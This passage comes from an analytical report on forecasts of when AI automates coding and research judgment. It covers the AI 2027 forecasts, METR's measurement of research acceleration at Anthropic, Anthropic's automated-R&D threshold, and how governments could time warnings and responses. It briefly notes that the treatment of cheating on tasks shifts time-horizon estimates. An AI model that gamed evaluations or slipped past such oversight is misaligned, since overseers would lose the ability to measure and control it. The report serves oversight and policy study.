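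The slope also determines whether better taste can keep accelerating progress by itself. If coding and computing power stop improving, each doubling of taste still doubles research effort. But software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^(1/*m*) during that doubling, which makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^(β/*m*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β/*m* − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is 1.21 at the median settings, so the doublings slow down. The AI Futures Project found that they speed up in 38% of its simulations.

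A wide spread in human taste shortens the interval, even though it puts the best researcher further ahead of the median. In the simulation, AI climbs a fixed number of standard deviations per doubling of effective compute, so the climb takes the same number of doublings whatever the spread. A wider spread makes each step a larger improvement in taste. If the top researcher were more than about 5.3 times as good as the median, instead of 3.7 times, the doublings of taste would speed up in the median case too. That difference is small given how uncertain the ratio is, and the forecasters' survey on differences in taste had only 12 responses.

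Limited computing power for experiments lengthens the interval, for the reason the bottleneck formula gave earlier. The forecasters are very unsure how severe the limit is. Their 90% range for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times. The table shows what each end of that range, and a value of 20 in between, would mean if automation multiplied coding labor by 100:

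| Speedup from unlimited coding labor | Speedup from 100 times the labor | Interval from median taste |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 2.2 years |
| 20 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 years |
| 201 times | 3.3 times | 1.1 years |

Raising the ceiling a hundredfold only halves the interval between automated coding and automated research judgment, because a hundred times as much labor still falls far short of the higher ceilings, and because growth in training compute improves research taste whether or not coding speeds up research.

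### The forecasts since AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described one possible future in detail. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, coding agents become good enough to substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) follows by early 2028. In a companion takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher five months later, in August.

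The takeoff forecast used a simpler method than the later simulation to arrive at short intervals. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. If people needed four years and AI made research ten times as fast throughout, the step would take just under five months.

The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates for the superhuman coder were later, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. With median settings, the new simulation from December 2025 put that milestone in December 2031, whereas one of the AI 2027 methods had put it in January 2027. About two years of this roughly five-year delay came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

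At this point the project also switched to the automated coder and to its newer definition of the superhuman AI researcher, so the dates before and after the change refer to different things:

| Forecast | Coding milestone | Superhuman AI researcher | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | August 2027, older definition | 5 months |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder, mid-2032 | — | — |
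| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder, late 2029 | — | — |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder, mid-2028 | — | — |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | — | End of 2028 | — |
| All the forecasters, November 2026 | — | 2027 | — |

The headline forecasts from December and April covered only coding, but the December post also helps bound the time between automated coding and automated research judgment. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. If AI takes over research on the way to superintelligence, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before superintelligence, so its chances of arriving within those periods are at least 30% and 60%. Lifland's median time from the automated coder to superintelligence was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

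In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. It also added a new way to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon it corresponds to, or whether any finite one would be enough. The new method takes the speedup that AI gives software engineers, subtracts 1, and extrapolates how often the remainder doubles. With each doubling, a speedup of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5.

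In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Combining this with his April date for the automated coder puts the two milestones roughly half a year apart. Both dates use the newer definitions, but they come from different updates. The same subtraction for Lifland puts the superhuman AI researcher before the automated coder, which is impossible because a superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder. His automated coder median would have been around the end of 2030 after April's change, while his median for the superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 before November.

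The median time between automated coding and automated research judgment can differ from the gap between their median dates, even when both dates come from the same forecast. Suppose coding is equally likely to be automated in 2027, 2029 or 2035, and research judgment follows one, three or one years later, respectively. The median dates are 2029 and 2032, three years apart, but the median interval is one year.

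### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts more than any other evidence that year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read it as showing that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the forecast chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%. By Greenblatt's rule, described earlier, a speedup that large would require staff to work about 2.6 times as fast.

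All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their methods give these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Longest interval if coding isn't yet automated |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 | 3 months |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 | 8 or 10 months |
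| Extrapolating AI's speedup per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 | 8 or 13 months |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Late 2027 | About a year |
| Extrapolating employees' reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 | About 20 months |

The right-hand column shows the number of months from the update's publication on 10 November. If no company had an automated coder by then, each figure is the longest the interval could be. Anthropic said in September that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from substituting for its engineers, which suggests that no company had one, although Anthropic has since trained stronger internal models.

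The February date is the most precise and probably the least reliable. To get it, the forecasters ran the simulation many times with different settings and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's finding. Few runs matched, and those that did have unusual settings. In the median remaining run, AI already had a median researcher's taste in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations. When the forecasters also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date became later. The scarcity of matching runs may also mean that the equations are wrong, which discarding runs can't correct. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion.

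All the methods that rely on METR's finding share its uncertainty. If the overall speedup were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 instead of 1.7, and far more of the original simulations would fit.

Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger thezvi agrees with moving the date earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, and that much of what it showed should have changed their minds months earlier.

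### The case for a longer interval

FutureSearch, a forecasting group that co-wrote the AI 2027 timelines forecast, disagreed with its partners from the start. Its median for the superhuman coder was 2033. Dan Schwarz explains that both groups expected AI to master a benchmark of eight-hour research coding tasks at about the same time. They disagreed about how long it would then take to get from that point to a superhuman coder:

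| Remaining step | FutureSearch | AI 2027's other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Handle very large programs | 11 months | 3 months |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Become cheap and fast enough | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Everything else, such as coordination between agents | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Total | 57.5 months | 18.3 months |

The largest disagreement was over working without feedback. Schwarz argues that if a programming task takes a person six months, companies may need about six months to produce training examples or check the results, so building an AI to do such tasks could hardly take much less time. The argument applies even more strongly to research directions, whose value may take years to appear, so it supports a long wait for automated judgment.

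But FutureSearch's forecast was about coding, and accepting its date doesn't require accepting a long gap before automated research judgment. The reasons behind the forecast could also imply a short gap. Working from a vague description and deciding what a team should do first both require judgment. If a superhuman coder has to learn these skills, it will arrive later but with more of a researcher's abilities.

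AI's lead on coding tasks that are easy to check is a different reason to expect a long gap. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, where its author had expected a factor of four. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. The horizon on easy-to-verify tasks is therefore about 40 to 60 times as long as on everyday work. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, everyday work trails by 19 to 21 months.

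This is only a rough guide to the lag, because everyday work at an AI company includes a lot of engineering as well as research decisions, and an automated coder would have to do that engineering too. The lag could also be longer, since Naam found a much larger gap between benchmarks and real work.

The simulation may also be wrong about where taste comes from. It ties taste to effective compute, so in the simulation a bigger or more efficiently trained model automatically has better taste. If taste comes mainly from seeing how experiments turn out, a shortage of chips would slow the growth of taste as well as the research it guides. Some of that experience would also go out of date as methods changed.

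Averaging taste across the staff may also make the interval look too short because, in a real laboratory, a few exceptional people may set the direction for everyone else. The laboratory would then already benefit from something close to the best researcher's taste, and an AI with median taste would add almost nothing. The feedback from better taste to faster progress would begin only when the AI overtook those few people.

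### The case for almost no interval

If coding and research taste are the same skill applied to smaller and larger tasks, an AI could reach both milestones at nearly the same time. Writing a function involves few choices, but a month-long programming project requires deciding what to try, when to stop and whether to believe a result. An AI that can replace every engineer on projects of that length may have little left to learn about planning research. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo similarly guessed that taste would be improving significantly by the time AI agents made coding 10 or 100 times as fast.

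An automated coder also shortens whatever gap remains by speeding up the research that improves its successor's judgment. A company with almost unlimited coding labor could move towards projects that need less computing power. Lifland gave this shift as one reason to expect a faster takeoff than the one in his simulation, which assumes that the mix of research stays the same.

In the simulation, runs that automate coding early also tend to have a short interval before automated research judgment. The forecasters assumed that fast improvement in coding tends to accompany fast improvement in research taste, and the settings that make AI more useful before coding is automated also make it more useful afterwards. The doublings of taste speed up at least as sharply as they did in AI 2027 in 17% of all runs, and in about 35% of runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo is not sure the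 link is real, because if coding takes longer to automate, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, and research could accelerate very quickly once AI takes it over.

The strict definition of an automated coder also makes a short interval more likely, because it includes the few engineering decisions that need judgment. If those decisions are the last part of engineering that AI learns, it may write nearly all the company's code for a year or more before it qualifies as an automated coder. The measured interval would then be short because the coding milestone came late, even if judgment took just as long to develop.

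## How early would a government warning based on coding skill fire?

Suppose a government decides to sound an alarm when AI reaches a stated level of coding skill. Officials can't act on the day a model reaches that level, because someone first has to notice it and check the result. The time they have left is the lead time:

$$L=t_{acc}-t_{code}-d$$

Here *t_code* is the date AI reaches the coding level, *t_acc* is the date of the acceleration the government wants to prevent, and *d* is the time it takes to detect and confirm that AI has reached the coding level. The warning is useful if *L* is greater than *R*, the time officials need to choose a response and carry it out.

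### Three cases

Suppose a government takes 4 months to confirm a warning and 12 to respond. It might spend those 12 months hiring evaluators, obtaining legal powers and negotiating with the companies.

| When research accelerates | Lead time | Compared with the 12 months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months after AI reaches the coding level | 20 months | 8 months to spare |
| 6 months after | 2 months | 10 months short |
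| 6 months before | −10 months | 22 months short |

In the middle row, AI reaches the coding level before research speeds up, as most forecasters expect, but the warning still fails. With these delays, the warning works only if research starts to speed up at least 16 months after AI reaches that level. In four of the five forecasting methods in the AI Futures Project's November update, automated research judgment arrives at most 13 months after automated coding, and research would start to speed up before then.

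In the bottom row, research has been accelerating for 10 months when officials confirm the warning and for 22 months when they finish responding. If the pace doubled at the start, AI has made as much progress in those 22 months as it would have made in 44 months at the old pace.

With preparation, officials could respond in time in the middle case. If they could confirm the warning in one month and respond in three, they would have a five-month lead, two months more than the response requires. The faster response saves nine months and the faster confirmation saves three. Neither helps enough in the bottom case, where the warning would be six months late even if officials confirmed it instantly.

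To judge whether a warning is early, the government also has to decide how large a research speedup it wants to forestall. AI speeds up research gradually, so the same warning could come too late for a 1.5-fold speedup, just in time for a doubling, and years before a tenfold speedup.

### Which coding level?

The easiest measure of coding skill to monitor is the share of a company's code that AI writes. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September the figure was above 90%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The automated coder and the superhuman coder, defined at the start, are much higher levels of coding skill.

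Two dates help compare these levels with the speedup METR measured at Anthropic. Benchmark scores began to rise faster around October 2025, though METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part at first. The earliest date for which METR has called a full doubling plausible is 15 July 2026.

| Coding level | When AI reached it at Anthropic | Before the trend steepened in October 2025? | Before a doubling in July 2026? |
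|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of merged code | By May 2026 | Unlikely | Yes, by at least six weeks |
| Automated coder | Probably not by early November 2026 | No | No |
| Superhuman coder | Later than the automated coder | No | No |

The entries for the automated coder rest on Anthropic's own statements. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers. This test is harder than the one for the automated coder because it includes the scientists. A model could in principle replace the engineers and still fail it, but that is unlikely for a model that does not seem close to passing.

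Only the code-share alarm would have fired before the doubling, and it would have given officials almost no time. If it had fired at the end of May and confirmation had taken four months, officials would have had an answer at the end of September, about eleven weeks after the July date. An alarm set at 50% would have fired earlier, but Anthropic's published figures don't show how much earlier.

A warning with a low threshold also fires at companies where little has changed. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organization RAND, reports that AI now generates most new code at several leading laboratories. A warning set at half of new code would have fired at each of them. Yet OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen only 17% faster than the industry's earlier trend.

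Code share is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. If Anthropic's contributors had still written 20% of their eightfold larger output by hand, they would have been writing 1.6 times as much code as before. AI can reach a high share by adding a lot of new code, without replacing any human coding. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it becomes less useful to officials as AI improves. A rise from 90% to 95% could accompany a small change in how a company works or a complete reorganization.

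Time horizons don't have this ceiling, so an agency could set its alarm at any level. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, AI reaches a 10-hour time horizon 14.4 months, or four doublings, before it reaches 160 hours. Suppose research accelerates six months after AI reaches 160 hours. An alarm at 160 hours has a lead time of 2 months, which gives the government too little time, while an alarm at 10 hours has a lead time of 16.4 months, which is enough. AI learns to code before it learns to do research in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of level.

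That precision is partly an illusion because evaluators don't know the horizons well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, the warning would come 4.3 months early or late. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47% and brings the warning forward by one to two months.

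How cheating is treated matters even more. METR's two lower estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 and 71 hours, differ by nine and a half months of progress at the current rate, which is longer than the gap in the middle case.

Even a perfect coding test measures only one model, usually working alone on a fixed budget, whereas the speed of research depends on how a whole company uses its models. If a company doubles its number of agents, its research may speed up while the model's test score stays the same. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. At a company with 1,000 research engineers, that would be enough agents to meet the numerical condition for a superhuman coder, though not the condition on speed.

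### Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one

No government has yet used a warning of this kind, but Anthropic has applied something similar to itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, contains a threshold for automated research and development. The threshold is based on acceleration rather than coding skill, but its history is still the best available evidence on how long it takes to detect and confirm such a change.

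According to Zinner, a company can meet the threshold either by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by making as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline pace. Anthropic uses two baselines, the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has ever sustained without such help. If those were 10 and 12 points a year on some index, a pace of 22 points would be more than double the first but less than double the second.

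The doubling must also meet two further conditions. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one.

In its first risk report of 2026, released in February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. The report drew on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion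 because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research. METR asked Anthropic to add indicators that would give earlier warning.

Anthropic then changed the threshold. The table of contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition for the automation of AI research, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the new definitions as more detailed than the simple statements they replaced. The extra detail probably made the threshold easier to apply, but the February and August assessments used different definitions.

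The August report, published on the 14th, covered February to July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but was noticeably less confident in that rating because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Those tests could no longer distinguish a model that was just good enough from one that was far better. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

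In the autumn the most informative statements came from an unexpected place. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American companies that do so must tell investors about the risks they face. Zinner compares three versions of one passage in its filings:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past. It also disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
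- On 10 November, it announced that it had determined the threshold to be met. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed in current ones.

METR published two reports on 5 November, between the second and third filings. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by July. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' separate assessment of October's pace that the company now seemed to have crossed it.

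In the system card for Mythos 5.2, published the day before the final filing, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's direction. But a regulator whose rule applied only to individual models would have concluded from the card that nothing had happened.

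Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing also did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace and of where it stood against the policy.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had responded to the pace of development by moving the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). It would also try barring a new leading model from research on its successor for the first 14 days after training. Amodei presented these steps as experiments and did not attribute the delay to any incident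 (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). They came 20 days after the threshold decision, compared with 12 months in the examples, but a company can reschedule its own training run without passing a law.

### How long did confirmation take?

The length of the delay depends on when Anthropic crossed the line, which is still in dispute.

| Starting point | Time until Anthropic's decision on 10 November 2026 |
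|---|---|
| Benchmark scores begin to rise faster, October 2025 | About 13 months |
| Kwa publishes an estimate based on code output, 8 July 2026 | 125 days |
| Earliest date on which METR finds a crossing plausible, 15 July | 118 days |
| METR starts its investigation, 12 August | 90 days |

If the crossing came in mid-July, confirmation took almost exactly the four months assumed earlier. October 2025 is too early a date for the crossing, because the threshold requires automation to play a substantial part and METR doubts that it did at first. If Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 10 November, the decision was a forecast. The policy allows such forecasts, which Zinner considers important because, as Anthropic's filing acknowledges, much of the evidence consists of lagging indicators.

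Measuring a rate of progress takes time because it requires scores from several models. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. After three months, the faster path is only 2.25 points above the slower one. If individual models typically land 3 points above or below the trend, that gap is too small to distinguish the two paths. After a year, the gap is 9 points and fairly obvious. Each score also lags the research behind it by months, because that research took place before the model was trained.

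Outsiders wait even longer, because a company's staff can use unreleased models while the public can test only older ones. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training an unreleased system called Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. An agency that relied on released models would have been measuring the previous generation.

In July, Kwa estimated an uplift of 2.5 from Anthropic's published count of merged code alone. By Greenblatt's rule, that corresponds to research going 1.66 times as fast. METR's estimate of 1.9 came four months later. One advantage of coding as an early signal is that code counts are available every day, unlike a trend in benchmark scores.

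But others, including colleagues at METR, disputed Kwa's figure at the time. Under the same rule, Rush's lower estimate of a 1.6-fold gain in output implies that research goes only 1.3 times as fast. In July, an official looking at the same count of merged code could reasonably have concluded that a doubling was either close or still some way off.

Much of the delay arose because METR began only after Anthropic invited it and then spent 11 weeks collecting data. Anthropic has since offered six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Evaluators already inside a company could start work the day a new model finishes training. But they would still depend on the company's cooperation, which is why some critics already doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic.

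The redactions in METR's report also affect who counts as having been warned. They covered forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its November decision. A government with only the public documents would have had a conclusion it couldn't check. That may be enough for an agency to start asking questions, but it is a weak basis for ordering a company to stop a training run.

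### What would set off a response under existing rules?

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published in September 2025, lists the EU AI Act and a White House national security memorandum among the official documents that highlight the danger of AI that builds AI. For officials to know when to act on that danger, a rule must also specify what to measure, who has to report it, the level at which to act, and the consequence of reaching that level.

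The most obvious gap is in reporting. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting by leading laboratories on how much of their research AI does, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Any agency that wanted to use one of these quantities as a trigger would first have to make companies disclose it. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and bills in Congress, but for now each company decides how much access outside evaluators get.

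The clearest public notice that Anthropic had met its threshold came in a prospectus, which securities law required because Anthropic happened to be selling shares that month. That law exists to protect investors, and it would not have required a prospectus from a private company with no plans to sell shares.

Amodei's November essay proposes rules with more of the missing parts. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These are one executive's suggestions to legislators, and he leads a company that they would regulate. Alongside Anthropic's own policy, they compare as follows:

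| Rule | What sets it off | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The company's pace of progress | Two years' progress in one | Tighter security, closer monitoring and further reports |
| Amodei's waiting period | A new model far more capable than earlier ones | Not specified | The model can't help build its successor for 60 to 90 days |
| Amodei's safety standards | A model passes a capability level without matching safety measures | For a qualified agency to set | The agency can block training or release |

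None of the three uses coding skill as its trigger. But Amodei proposes no threshold values for the last rule, so an agency could choose a level of coding skill. Diario TI reports that he has in mind an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that the Institute for Progress wants to see better funded. He would also require companies to assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, so officials would not have to wait for its release.

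Unlike the other rules, the waiting period starts whenever a much better model appears, so nobody has to detect an acceleration first. That helps if detection is slow, but 60 to 90 days may be too short to confirm an acceleration. Under the rule, a model that finished training on 15 July 2026 could have started work on its successor between mid-September and mid-October. Anthropic's decision on the threshold came four to eight weeks after that. Amodei's proposal would let the agency extend the wait, but the agency would need some evidence to justify doing so.

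Under its policy, Anthropic also treats its threshold as a deadline for preparation. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by the time the company reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. This is sensible because it is hard to tell exactly when the threshold is crossed. Officials could likewise plan to finish preparing by the time AI reaches the chosen level of coding skill, instead of starting then.

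### What a false alarm costs

An agency can always get more lead time by setting a lower coding threshold, but this causes more false alarms. If benchmarks overstate the real-world 80% horizon 33-fold, as Naam estimates for OpenAI, a model with an eight-hour horizon on the benchmarks could be relied on for only about 15 minutes of real research work. A government that treated the eight-hour mark as proof that AI could do a researcher's daily job would be badly wrong.

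The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what officials do about it. In the Hyperdimensional essay on weak and strong recursion, Dean Ball worries that fear of self-improvement will lead governments to ban the use of AI to improve AI, which would hold back progress in fields such as biomedicine. He also points out that the leading companies rely on AI for monitoring, security and alignment research, so a broad ban could slow safety work too. Amodei's waiting period would exempt safety work for this reason.

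Ball has nevertheless supported embedded evaluators, disclosure of worrying incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits, which do little harm if the alarm is false. His objection therefore applies much more to drastic responses than to warnings, which suggests that more drastic responses should require stronger evidence.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let *p* be the chance that research really is about to accelerate, *B* the net benefit of responding if it is, and *F* the cost of responding if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile when

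$$p>\frac{F}{F+B}$$

Suppose that requiring companies to share data would do 1 unit of harm if the alarm were false and 9 units of good if it were true. Officials should then require it whenever *p*, the probability that the alarm is true, is above 10%. If halting training would do 30 units of harm in a false alarm and 20 units of good in a true one, officials should halt it only when *p* is above 60%.

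Suppose a coding alarm means a 30% chance of a doubling within a year, which justifies collecting data but not halting training. Suppose also that a second indicator gives a positive result in 80% of cases where a doubling is coming and in 10% of cases where it isn't. A positive result would raise the chance to 77%, enough to justify the halt. A negative result would lower it to 9%, and officials could drop even the data requirement. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any second indicator that is reasonably accurate and doesn't simply repeat what the coding alarm measured.

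### What to pair with a coding alarm

A second coding test would add little to the first, because the same optimistic scoring could inflate both. Officials would learn more from measures of judgment. Shadow evaluations come closest to testing it directly, but they are slow and depend on teams willing to share unpublished work. Companies could continuously track the share of a model's improvement that comes from AI's own ideas, one of the figures that Sarma and colleagues find missing. But they would have to decide who deserves credit for an idea that a researcher and an agent developed together, and two companies might decide differently.

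However, a measure of AI's judgment could stay low even while AI speeds up research. Fast coding seems to have doubled the pace of research at Anthropic while people still made the main decisions. A government that waited for AI to show both coding skill and judgment would have missed the acceleration that METR measured.

Measures of acceleration would have detected the speedup, since they count it whatever its cause. But they are slow. By the time a benchmark trend is clear, the doubling it confirms has already happened, and the government may want to forestall the next one.

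Anthropic's R&D Automation Index falls between the two. It rates how much of each part of the work AI does, from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with full autonomy. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area. The share at AL4, where Claude leads, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If it grew by equal amounts or equal percentages each month, it passed 10% between April and June. An alarm set at 10% would then have gone off before the July date, at roughly the same time as one based on 80% of merged code. But Anthropic published the February and August figures together in September, so outside officials would have learned that the share had passed 10% three to five months late.

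These strengths suggest using the signals in sequence. Crossing a low threshold for coding skill could prompt officials to collect data, place evaluators in companies and draft emergency powers, which are useful steps even if acceleration is years away. If that work takes nine of the twelve months in the earlier example, only three remain when a measure of acceleration or judgment gives a positive result. Officials would reserve any delays to training for this second stage.

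Requiring every signal before doing anything produces fewer false alarms, but it delays the warning until the slowest signal appears. Acting fully on any one signal gives an earlier warning at the risk of more false alarms. If three independent indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 27%.

A sequence works only if the second signal arrives in time and is trustworthy. Both signals would come largely from the companies' own records, and a company facing a costly delay would have a reason to interpret a borderline figure favorably. The speedup of 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures would have fallen just short of a threshold of 2. An agency could reduce the problem by defining the measures itself and having its own staff calculate them from the raw data. It could also strengthen the response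 gradually as the estimate rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so that small differences in the estimate would matter much less.
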